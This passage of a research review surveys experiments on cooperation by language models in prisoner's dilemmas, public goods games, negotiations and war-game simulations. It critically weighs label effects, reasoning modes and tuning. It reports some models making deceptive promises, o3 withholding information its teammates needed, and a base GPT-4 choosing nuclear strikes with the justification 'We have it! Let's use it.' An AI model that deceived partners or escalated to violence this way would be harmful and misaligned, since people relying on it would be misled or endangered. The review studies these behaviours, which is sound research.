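The base version of Llama 3 8B provides the most direct evidence on whether tuning created the cooperative bias. Its probability of cooperation passed 0.60 by layer 13, peaked near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and stayed high through the final layer. If preference tuning had created the bias, it should have been weaker or absent in the base model. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the bias comes from pretraining and that tuning restrains it. They suspect it arises from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, but didn't test this.

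One pair of models is limited evidence for that conclusion. Both curves also come from an earlier protocol, which drew its prompts without a fixed random seed. In earlier measurements, the tuned 8B model peaked at about 0.80 instead of 0.95. For Llama 3 70B, new prompts and a corrected calculation changed the final value from 0.45 to 0.82. At the last layer, the base and tuned 8B models differ by about 0.6, more than either change, and both were measured with the same protocol. The direction of the difference is therefore believable, but its size is uncertain.

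The base model also never played a game in this study. Its curve could reflect a preference for a particular answer, as with the three base models in Liu and colleagues' comparison that cooperated almost regardless of cost. The prompts listed "Cooperate" first, and the researchers didn't try neutral labels on the base model. The comparison also leaves out the version after supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show which training stage added the correction. It also doesn't show that tuning restrains cooperation in larger models, because the study didn't include the base version of Llama 3 70B, whose tuned version ended at 0.82.

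A second matched pair shows that tuning can change lens values considerably while barely changing choices. Ferraz and colleagues gave the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 72B a single decision in each of 144 two-player games. They labelled the options J and P, and presented each game four times to balance the labels and their order. The two versions made the same choice in 555 of 576 cases. Yet just before the answer, the lens values followed the payoffs fairly closely in the tuned model (a correlation of 0.73) and hardly at all in the base model (0.13). The Llama curves alone therefore can't establish that tuning made the model less cooperative.

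The Qwen pair is not a strong test of cooperation specifically, because the prisoner's dilemma is only one of the 144 games. Both versions also received plain-text prompts, so the comparison may miss effects of tuning that appear only in the chat format.

### The words "Cooperate" and "Defect"

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then changed the prompt in stages, returning to direct prompting and self-play. They removed the statement about the equilibrium, replaced the game's name with a neutral description, rescaled the payoffs (doubling each and adding 1), and finally renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square". The table shows the first player's average cooperation rate:

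| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No statement about the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| No name for the game | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Neutral action labels | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models almost always cooperated when the options were labeled "Cooperate" and "Defect", but their cooperation rates fell by 42 to 64 percentage points when neutral labels replaced those words. The rise in the probability of cooperation in Llama 3 8B's later layers also disappeared. With neutral labels, that probability peaked at layer 8 and then declined to 0.15.

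The correction in the last layer can't explain why Llama 3 8B defects in the named game. The model's cooperation rose from 2% to 51% when the prompt didn't name the game, and to 100% with rescaled payoffs, but its lens curve barely changed across the four prompts that kept the original action words, always ending between 0.36 and 0.39. The researchers suggest that the model recognises the prisoner's dilemma and gives the familiar answer.

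The rescaling result may not generalise either. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that payoff scale does affect cooperation, and that how much depends on the model and the language of the prompt.

#### How a word could have such a large effect

As with the memory curse, the players' reactions to each other may magnify a small effect. If two Grim Trigger players each have a 1% chance of defecting by accident in any round, their chance of getting through 50 rounds without a defection is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A word that removed those accidents would raise the share of fully cooperative games from about 37% to 100%.

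Models also still cooperated under neutral labels, at rates of 36 to 72%. Those rates are not especially low compared with the human rates of 9 to 56% in the experiments covered earlier, though the rules differ. They are rough estimates from three to five sampled runs of one game.

Cooperation was much rarer in six other social dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, averaging about 22% for Llama 3 8B, 21% for the 70B version, 7% for Qwen2.5 32B and under 1% for Qwen2.5 72B. Cooperation was also less valuable in these games, so the wording isn't the only reason for the difference. In four of the six, mutual cooperation earned at least one player only one point more than mutual defection.

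#### Which earlier results this puts in doubt

Fontana and colleagues call the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect" in their prompts, so the cooperation rates they report reflect a model's reaction to those words as well as to the payoffs. They suspected that Llama 2 preferred positive words. People may respond to the words too, so a fair comparison needs human players who saw the same labels.

The objection doesn't apply directly to Brookins and DeBacker, who called the actions A and B, or to Gao and Raffo, who used colours.

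Newer models can also cooperate when the options are labelled with letters. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, assigning the letters at random and randomizing the order of the options. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The size of that range is uncertain because Claude Opus 4.6 faced only fixed strategies, while GPT-5 Nano also played other models. Llama 3.3 70B, a later relative of the model that always cooperated in the named game, cooperated 14% of the time after its opponent had cooperated.

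### Cooperation across model families

*M-CARE* compares families of models instead of looking inside one. Copies of each model played ten matches of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round there was an 85% chance of another, so matches averaged about seven rounds. Claude Sonnet, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B always cooperated, while Claude Haiku cooperated about 95% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 71%.

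With only ten matches, even a model that defects at some point in a quarter of its matches would have about a 6% chance of never defecting. The differences between families could also come from pretraining data, tuning or the models' reactions to the prompt. Testing the base models would help separate these causes, but *M-CARE* didn't test them.

Instructions affected cooperation much more than the choice of family did. Haiku's cooperation fell from about 95% to 20% when one copy was told to win and be aggressive and the other was told never to lose. These instructions change the goal as well as the tone. Two players who always cooperate finish with equal scores, which is good for a player trying to earn points but not for one trying to win.

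## Reasoning models and newer releases that defect

Several tuned models hardly cooperate. Many of them are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether the reasoning itself lowers cooperation. Their title comes from a 2012 experiment in which people who decided quickly contributed more than those who took their time, although later experiments have had mixed results.

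The experiments began with GPT-4o in a public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either contributes all of them or keeps them. Contributions are doubled and split equally among all four players, so a contributor gets back only 50 of their own 100 points. The prompt sets no goal and describes future interaction as uncertain.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. The rate fell by about 60% when it had to reason in five or six steps, and was 33% with fifteen steps. In a second test, the researchers showed the model its first answer and asked it to consider the outcomes and respond again, which cut contributions to about 40%.

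The reflection result is weaker than the fifteen-step result. Asking a model to answer again hints that its first answer was wrong, and a model that starts at 96% cooperation can hardly move except down. Repeating the test on a model that starts by defecting would show whether reflection makes models more likely to defect or only makes them change their answers. The fifteen-step result is harder to explain this way, because a model that had only become undecided would end up near 50%.

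### Five pairs of models

Li and Shirado then compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from five developers. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials, and the average share it gave away as dictator:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% | 50% |
| o1 | 16% | 20% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3% | 2% | 30% |
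| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96% | 93% | 32% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 64% | 50% |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in all 15 comparisons, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude and Qwen provide the cleanest comparisons because the same model plays with extended thinking on or off, whereas OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o and the two may differ in other ways. With extended thinking on, Qwen's cooperation disappeared, while Claude's fell by only 4 to 6 points. DeepSeek-V3 also defected, despite having no reasoning mode and giving away almost half its points as dictator.

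The order of the options may have inflated some of the high rates. Cooperating was always Option A, and so was punishing in two other games. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 396 of 400 decisions across these four games, so it may have preferred the first option. But option order can't explain the whole effect, because the reasoning models also gave less in the dictator game, where they answer with a number instead of choosing between options.

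The punishment games suggest that o1 avoids giving up its own points but isn't hostile. In one of them, a model could give up 6 points to take 30 from a player who had taken points from someone else. GPT-4o did this in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking did it every time.

### How free-riding spreads

Groups of four then played ten rounds of the public goods game in every mix of GPT-4o and o1, with the results visible after each round. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started at 95% and o1 at 20%, as Li and Shirado report in an earlier version of the paper. The combined rate was therefore 57.5% in the first round and later settled below 50%. o1's contributions rose slightly as the game went on, but GPT-4o's fell by more.

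The payoffs help explain why free-riding outscores contributing. All four players receive the same share of the pool, but a free-rider also keeps its 100 points, so it finishes each round 100 points ahead of every contributor. GPT-4o could see this and contributed less, especially when more of the other players were o1. This shrank the pool that o1 had been benefiting from.

Four copies of GPT-4o gained a total of 3,932 points over ten rounds, while four copies of o1 gained 740. Each contribution adds a net 100 points to the group's total, so a group could gain at most 4,000. GPT-4o therefore contributed about 98% of the time and o1 about 19%.

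### Paying to punish free-riders

Human groups can often stop this kind of decline by punishing free-riders. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with the same option. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group with or without sanctions and contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's pool. The pool was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the group's members. Agents in the group with sanctions could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gave another agent one token or took three away. The prompt again gave the agents no goal.

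| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Pattern over the rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People (a 2006 experiment) | 18.3 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | Increasingly cooperative |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | Increasingly cooperative |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | Unstable |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | No change |
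| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | No change |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | Increasingly defecting |

o1-mini left the group with sanctions, and its contributions collapsed. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept giving about ten tokens whatever the others did. The two unstable models swung between cooperation and defection, but the researchers could afford only one run of each.

More reasoning does not always mean less cooperation, since o3-mini contributed more at higher effort. But at high effort its agents averaged only 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 each would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Every contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, so contributions alone should have brought the average to about 47.5. Punishment must account for the shortfall of about 10 tokens, because rewards only move tokens from one agent to another.

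People in the 2006 experiment punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o hardly ever punished.

The researchers also had GPT-4o classify the justifications that agents wrote for their decisions. Agents that grew more cooperative appealed to cooperation 63 percentage points more often than agents that increasingly defected, while the latter cited the Nash equilibrium 32 points more often. In one example, o1-mini wrote that nothing enforces cooperation in the group without sanctions, so it would earn the most by contributing nothing.

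That reasoning is correct. Llama's is less sound, since it relies on a higher contribution raising Llama's own payoff. When all seven agents share a pool, a contributor gets back only 0.23 tokens for each one it contributes (1.6 ÷ 7), so contributing raises its payoff only if it changes how the others behave. Some of the cooperation that disappears when models reason may therefore have come from a miscalculation rather than concern for the group. The justifications are only suggestive evidence, because a model can write one that played no part in its decision.

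### Models told to maximise their own points

*CoopEval* removes the ambiguity about the goal by telling each model to maximise its own points. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. All except GPT-4o defected almost every time in one-round games. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

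The finding that even non-reasoning models defect depends mostly on Gemini 3 Flash. Every other model had to reason step by step before choosing, including Qwen3-30B, which *CoopEval* counts as a non-reasoning model.

Defecting earns the most points in a single round, so these models were following their instructions, and the result can't show how they would behave without those instructions. The more informative part of the benchmark changes the rules so that players can earn more by cooperating. In the table, a score of 0 means players earned what they would if everyone defected, and 1 means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

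| Change to the rules | Score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, whose past moves are visible | 0.32 | not tested |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts that attach payments to actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A contract can remove the dilemma. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If they agree that a lone defector gives the cooperator 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does. The models proposed and voted on such contracts themselves.

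A mediator works similarly. It might cooperate on behalf of all players if they all delegate to it, and defect on behalf of those who delegated if anyone refuses.

Reputation helped least, and adding information about partners' past partners lowered the score further, to 0.23. Models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with those with no history.

### Developers and generations

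Affonso's comparison of 25 models covers several generations from the same developers. The rates below combine ten games, mostly prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games:

| Model line | Cooperation, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | 50.3% (GPT-4o), 38.5% (GPT-4.1), 6.3% (GPT-5) |
| OpenAI Nano | 15.1% (GPT-4.1), 1.5% (GPT-5) |
| OpenAI, larger models | 53.7% (GPT-4.1), 23.0% (GPT-5.3), 48.4% (GPT-5.4) |
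| Google Flash | 8.3% (2.0), 28.5% (2.5), 56.8% (3) |
| Google Pro | 56.2% (3), 35.7% (3.1) |
| Anthropic Sonnet | 69.0% (4.5), 70.9% (4.6) |
| Anthropic Opus | 70.4% (4.5), 71.5% (4.6) |

Newer models don't generally defect more than older ones. OpenAI's small models cooperated less with each generation, Google's Flash models cooperated more, and the larger OpenAI models' cooperation fell and then recovered.

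Cooperation fell eightfold from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. Affonso describes OpenAI's decline as 33-fold, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller line. Between the two Mini models, the defection rate rose from about 50% to 94%, which is less than double. Affonso wrongly warns that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times more often.

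The newest models in the comparison came out in early 2026. Cooperation has changed a lot between releases, in both directions, so these rates are a poor guide to later models.

### Messages, managers and defectors

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, found an even wider spread. Five copies of a model played 20 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens each per round, at first without messages or a manager:

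| Model | Decisions with any contribution | Average contribution (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 8.4 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.5 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0.0 |

The study counts a contribution of even one token as cooperation, so Claude scored 100% while keeping half its tokens. Gemini ranked third by this measure but contributed the most. Gemini's ranking is also unreliable, because it contributed in only 55.5% of decisions in a second experiment without messages or a manager.

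Seyedin and colleagues then added a manager that could reward and punish the other agents, and report that Grok's cooperation rose from 16% to 100%. The agents in those groups could also send messages, and Grok reached 95% with messages alone, so messaging accounts for most of the increase. Qwen contributed in 62% of decisions with messages alone and in 56 to 76% with a manager, depending on the type of manager. When there was no manager and all messages were public, about a third of Qwen's promises were deceptive by the study's criteria.

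A single defector didn't always make the other agents in a mixed group cooperate less. When four Claude agents played with one Qwen agent and no manager, cooperation stayed at 99.5%. When an unmanaged group included both Qwen and Grok, those two drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round. In Li and Shirado's experiment, GPT-4o's contributions declined even when the group had only one o1 agent, but those agents couldn't talk to each other.

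### Less than people, or less than before?

Like *COOPSHIFT*, these studies had no human players, so human cooperation rates have to come from other experiments. In Affonso's games, GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated 12 percentage points less than GPT-4o Mini, but its 38.5% rate is close to the 37% that people average in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. This comparison is loose because the models usually played ten rounds.

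In the dictator game, people typically give away 20 to 30%, according to Affonso. o1 gave 42% and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking gave 32%. Both gave less than their non-reasoning counterparts but more than people typically do. Only Qwen3-30B with extended thinking, at 10%, fell clearly below the human range.

In public goods games, people contribute about 38% of their endowment on average, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites. Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek gave more than that in Seyedin and colleagues' baseline, and Grok and Qwen gave far less. People cooperate much more when sanctions are available, and only Llama 3.3 70B matched them in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o was one of the increasingly cooperative models there, but it still cooperated less than people. The human benchmark with sanctions comes from a single experiment, and some of its figures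 cover only the final rounds.

GPT-5 Nano's 1.5% cooperation rate is lower than any human rate in the experiments covered earlier. At the other extreme, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, which was a known final round. People cooperate only 10 to 20% of the time in such rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Claude's opponents were fixed strategies, some of which always cooperate, so its final-round rate might be lower against people. Even so, this is some of the better evidence that a cooperative bias persists in recent models.

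### Why some models defect

The rules and the prompt can matter more than which model is playing. The table gives the share of their endowment that three models contributed in different studies' public goods games:

| Model | Li and Shirado (one decision) | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (with sanctions) | *CoopEval* (one round, maximise own points) | Seyedin and colleagues (20 rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
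| GPT-4o | 96% | 69% | about 20% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 72% | | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | | almost 0% | 50% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also cooperated 69% of the time in Affonso's games, so calling it a cooperator or a defector is uninformative unless the conditions are given.

Training is another possible cause. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with a correct answer, and if a model treats a one-round dilemma as one of these problems, the answer is "defect". But this training isn't necessary for defection, since GPT-4o's cooperation collapsed when a prompt asked it to reason in steps. The training isn't always sufficient either. Claude 3.7's cooperation barely changed with extended thinking, and in Affonso's data thinking lowered cooperation by half a point in Claude Haiku 4.5 and by two points in Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.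 These differences may be small because models without a thinking mode often wrote out their reasoning too. Among the seven model families Liu and colleagues studied, training on mathematics sharply reduced contributions in DeepSeekMath but left Nemotron's cooperation almost unchanged.

Li and Shirado suggest that human feedback made models generous, and that reasoning methods carried over a win-or-lose approach from programs built to beat people at games such as poker. The claim about human feedback conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding that preference tuning has no consistent effect on repeated play. The claim about reasoning methods is speculative, since the mathematics problems used to train reasoning models have no opponent.

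Some models fail to help others even when they would lose nothing by it, which makes self-interested calculation a less complete explanation. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by the other copies, and told them to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a simple cooperative program, the weaker o3-mini 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. When software made all the requests and the models only had to answer them, o3 reached 15% and Gemini 99%. When software answered all the requests instead, o3 reached 95%, so it was able to do the parts of the job other than answering requests.

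The reasoning model o3 withheld information even though it gained nothing by doing so, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, shared almost everything. Yadav and colleagues attribute the low scores of o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini to unwillingness to share. That explanation is doubtful for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game. Its score fell to 17% of the optimum only when software requested every missing piece in every round, so it may have failed to keep up with the number of requests.

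Differences in tuning between developers could explain why reasoning affects models so unevenly. Affonso found that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Anthropic's larger models fit this finding, since they all fall within 2.5 points of each other, but OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7%. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models are consistent because they are trained on written principles, although a comparison of finished models can't isolate the effect of one part of their training.

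Models may also defect because they recognise a textbook game and give the textbook answer. Step-by-step reasoning turned Llama 3 70B from constant cooperation to constant defection in the named prisoner's dilemma, and o1-mini cites the Nash equilibrium in its justifications. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested this explanation partly by rewriting their game as a story. Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated and o1-mini still defected, so familiar wording isn't necessary for defection, though a model could still recognise the payoffs. Recognition poorly explains o3's failure to share information, because no textbook solution to that task recommends withholding it.

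## Simulated conversations, disputes and international crises

Most of the experiments so far gave a model a few options and counted how often it chose the cooperative one. Agents in social simulations usually talk as well, which makes cooperation harder to define because an agent's tone may not match its willingness to compromise. For example, a friendly agent may refuse to give anything up.

### Friendly chatrooms

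Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, compared simulated group chats with human conversations. They chose a topic, gave each agent a social role, and had the agents take turns writing two or three sentences. Eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families chatted in groups of two to eight agents, and Llama 3.1 8B also chatted in groups of up to 32. The simulations produced 4,400 conversations in total. The human conversations came from PersonaChat and TopicalChat, two collections of chats between pairs of paid online workers.

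| Dimension | What the researchers measured | Models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Social roles | Occupations of the characters the models invented | Many more professionals, far fewer manual workers |
| Similarity | How close successive messages were in meaning | More repetitive |
| Topic persistence | How long keywords from early messages stayed important | Early topics dominated for longer |
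| Sentiment | Balance of positive and negative words | More positive |
| Word use | Share of words in psychological categories | Less disagreement and negation |

The models assign social roles to their characters in proportions that differ from global employment figures. Professionals make up 10.4% of the world's workers but 27 to 62% of the models' characters. Farm workers and people in elementary occupations make up 40.2% of workers but at most 6.4% of the characters. This bias probably comes from pretraining, since professionals also account for 52.2% of the occupations mentioned in a large collection of digitised books.

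The sentiment result may partly reflect message length. VADER, the program that scored the messages, adds up the values of the positive and negative words, and its standard overall score is s/√(s² + 15), where s is the total. One word worth 2 points gives a score of 0.46, and three such words give 0.84. If people wrote shorter messages than the models did, the models would look more positive even with the same tone. Length can't as easily explain the lack of disagreement, which the researchers measured as a share of all words.

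Although the models were more upbeat than people, they used fewer emotional and social words. The two reasoning models were less positive than the others, and the positivity of OpenAI's o3 was statistically indistinguishable from that of the people in TopicalChat. Reasoning similarly reduced cooperation in Li and Shirado's games.

The agents had no money or anything else at stake in these chats, so their agreement with their neighbours is evidence of agreeable language but not of cooperation.

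### Do raters prefer cheerful answers?

Bian and colleagues looked for a cause in two datasets of rated answers, PRISM and UltraFeedback. They counted answers rated above the midpoint of the scale as preferred and those below it as dispreferred. In both datasets, the preferred answers were more positive and closer in meaning to their prompts. The researchers conclude that preference tuning may teach models to be positive and repetitive.

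The evidence on positivity bears directly on what raters like, but it has several weaknesses:

- The datasets contain about 137,000 and 512,000 answers, so even a tiny difference would be statistically significant.
- UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI model, which leaves only PRISM as evidence about human raters.
- The analysis pools answers to different prompts. A question about holidays may attract cheerful answers and high ratings, while a question about war attracts neither. Preference tuning usually compares answers to the same prompt, so the relevant test is whether the more cheerful of two such answers tends to win.

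The study also didn't include any base models. Bian and colleagues themselves describe the link between alignment and the bias as correlational.

### An argument over a jersey

The KODIS dataset contains dispute conversations between two participants who play the buyer and seller of a basketball jersey. The buyer, who wanted the jersey for a sick nephew, believes the seller sent the wrong one, and each has posted a hostile review of the other. They negotiate over a refund, the reviews and apologies until one side accepts an offer or walks away.

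*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared 248 of these human disputes with 250 simulated ones for each of four models. Each agent received a personality based on the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The researchers sampled the traits to match their distribution among the human participants and expressed them in 15 adjectives with modifiers, such as "very talkative" or "a bit talkative".

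In the table, anger is an automatic classifier's average score for a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' figures are the human average plus the reported gap. The last column is the average difference between the two sides' final scores.

| Players | Disputes ending in a walk-away | Anger | Rounds | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 0.29 | 5.5 | 33.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0.65 | 7.3 | 34.5 |
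| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 0.47 | 6.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18% | 0.47 | 8.3 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 0.50 | 11.6 | 13.5 |

All four models sounded angrier than people, contrary to what the chatroom results would suggest. Claude was the angriest but never walked away. Gemini was only slightly angrier than the GPT models but walked away four times as often as people did. Claude would therefore rank as the least cooperative model if a simulation were scored on tone, but as the most cooperative if it were scored on how often models walked away.

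However, the anger scores are questionable. In one of Claude's disputes, the buyer offered to forgo the refund "if you could please apologize", and the classifier gave this message an anger score of 0.87. The seller's refusal to apologise scored 0.15. The same classifier scored the human messages, but it may make different errors on the models' more formal language.

If both sides receive the same score after a walk-away, more than half of Gemini's disputes count as equal, so its small score difference doesn't necessarily mean that it reached fairer deals.

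The researchers also had a language model label the negotiators' tactics, such as making a proposal, stating a fact or issuing a threat. Claude's mix of tactics was by far the closest to that of the human negotiators, although its anger differed the most from theirs.

### Did matching the personalities help?

Agents with the right mix of personalities could still express them wrongly, so Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, tested whether each trait had the same effect in models as in people. They compared the same human disputes with 500 disputes simulated with GPT-4o mini and 250 each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

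Personality traits mostly had different effects in people and in the models. More agreeable agents earned fewer points in all three models, but no trait significantly predicted people's scores. People's odds of accepting an offer fell by about 23% for each one-unit increase in neuroticism. None of the models showed this effect.

Some of these differences may come from noise in the human data. On one measure, how often negotiators answered one cooperative statement with another, an effect of 1.1 was highly significant in GPT-4o mini, while an effect of 4.0 was barely significant in people. Effects as large as some of those in the models could therefore go undetected in the human disputes.

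The assigned role affected the models' scores much more than people's. After accounting for personality, human buyers scored about 6 points more than sellers. Claude's buyers outscored its sellers by 24 points and Gemini's by 11, while GPT-4o mini's sellers outscored its buyers by 34. A researcher who used GPT-4o mini to study such disputes would conclude that sellers have a large advantage, although buyers had a small one in the human data.

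The models' readiness to make concessions came closest to a cooperative bias in these disputes. People began by establishing what had happened and turned to proposals and concessions later. The models made more proposals and concessions than people did, and they conceded earlier. Claude also usually responded to competitive statements by de-escalating, but GPT-4o mini escalated more readily than people did.

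The models still behaved differently from people when they were assigned matching personalities. Neither experiment included agents without assigned personalities, so it is unknown whether the matching made the models' behaviour any more like people's.

### Negotiations that end without agreement

Concessions don't guarantee a deal. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five agents negotiate a regulation for up to 15 turns. One agent represented a public authority and the others represented affected groups, such as banks or electricity users. Each agent had private objectives and red lines. On every turn, one agent chose to support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave, and briefly explained why. The authority would decide any issue still open at the end.

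Andric distinguishes between using a model as a solver, which should find the best move, and as a sampler, which should reproduce the range of things people might do, including mistakes and late compromises. He tested whether turning on a model's reasoning mode, which developers offer to make it a better solver, also affects how well it works as a sampler.

| Condition | Runs ending in agreement |
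|---|---|
| No private notes, reasoning off | 1 of 180 |
| No private notes, reasoning on | 0 of 135 |
| Structured private notes, reasoning off | 141 of 180 |

With reasoning on, DeepSeek V3.2 looked like a plausible negotiator, but all 15 of its runs in an electricity supply emergency ended without agreement. Its agents softened their positions in 14 of those runs, and no two runs followed the same path. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made only counterproposals, 225 times out of 225 in each of the three scenarios. A researcher who checked only for variety would reject GPT-5.2 and accept DeepSeek, although their negotiations always ended the same way.

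Agreement became common when the agents kept structured notes on each side's concessions and the issues still open. A ready-made summary of how far each party had softened didn't help, and neither did more space to write or general-purpose notes. Andric doesn't consider the results with structured notes realistic either, because some models compromised almost every time.

No people played these games, so the comparison with human behaviour is indirect. According to research that Andric cites, real negotiations over US regulations reach full consensus in about a third of cases. If the agents had the same chance of agreeing, the chance of no agreement in 15 runs would be only 0.2%. But the comparison depends on what the parties lose by disagreeing. Andric's agents lost nothing by leaving the decision to the authority, so refusing to agree may have been sensible.

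He answers that simple programs reached agreement under the same rules. One that conceded more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. This proves that the game allows agreement, but not that conceding was in an agent's interest. Because the scenarios don't assign points to outcomes, the study can't show which agents negotiated best or that these models are good solvers. It shows only that a feature meant to improve solving didn't make them better samplers.

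The simulations in *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* also support the finding that models can agree too little. Models that were not told to cooperate succeeded 50 to 60% less often than people had in earlier studies. Making the agents more agreeable had only a marginal effect.

Andric expects base models to have trouble with the required answer format but suspects that they would be better samplers. Shapira and colleagues' results on predicting bargaining decisions support that suspicion.

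### Eight nations and a nuclear option

Uncooperative behaviour can do much more harm in war games. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had eight copies of a model lead fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, each copy could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list that ran from trade talks to nuclear attack. The prompt gave each nation a history and goals, some of which conflicted, and stated that the actions would have real consequences.

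The researchers gave each action a weight, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, and added these up to get a nation's daily escalation score. The table shows averages over ten runs of a scenario that began without a conflict:

| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
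| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 base model | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

The escalation score depends partly on how many actions a model takes. GPT-4 never used violence but scored twice as high as Llama 2, which occasionally launched nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took about three times as many actions, and many small steps such as military build-ups can outweigh a few attacks. The same effect helps explain how GPT-3.5 could score higher than the base model.

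Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 is the closest this experiment comes to testing the effect of tuning. The tuned version launched no nuclear attacks in any of the three scenarios, while about 7% of the base model's actions were nuclear in each. One of the base model's justifications for a nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." The difference in rates may not mean that tuning made GPT-4 more peaceful, because random choice could produce a rate similar to the base model's. If two of the 27 available actions were nuclear strikes, an agent choosing at random would pick one 7.4% of the time.

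The base model also received less information, because its shorter context left no room for the list of past actions. Tuning may therefore have taught GPT-4 to avoid violence, or merely to choose actions that fit the situation.

### Simulated teams and human experts

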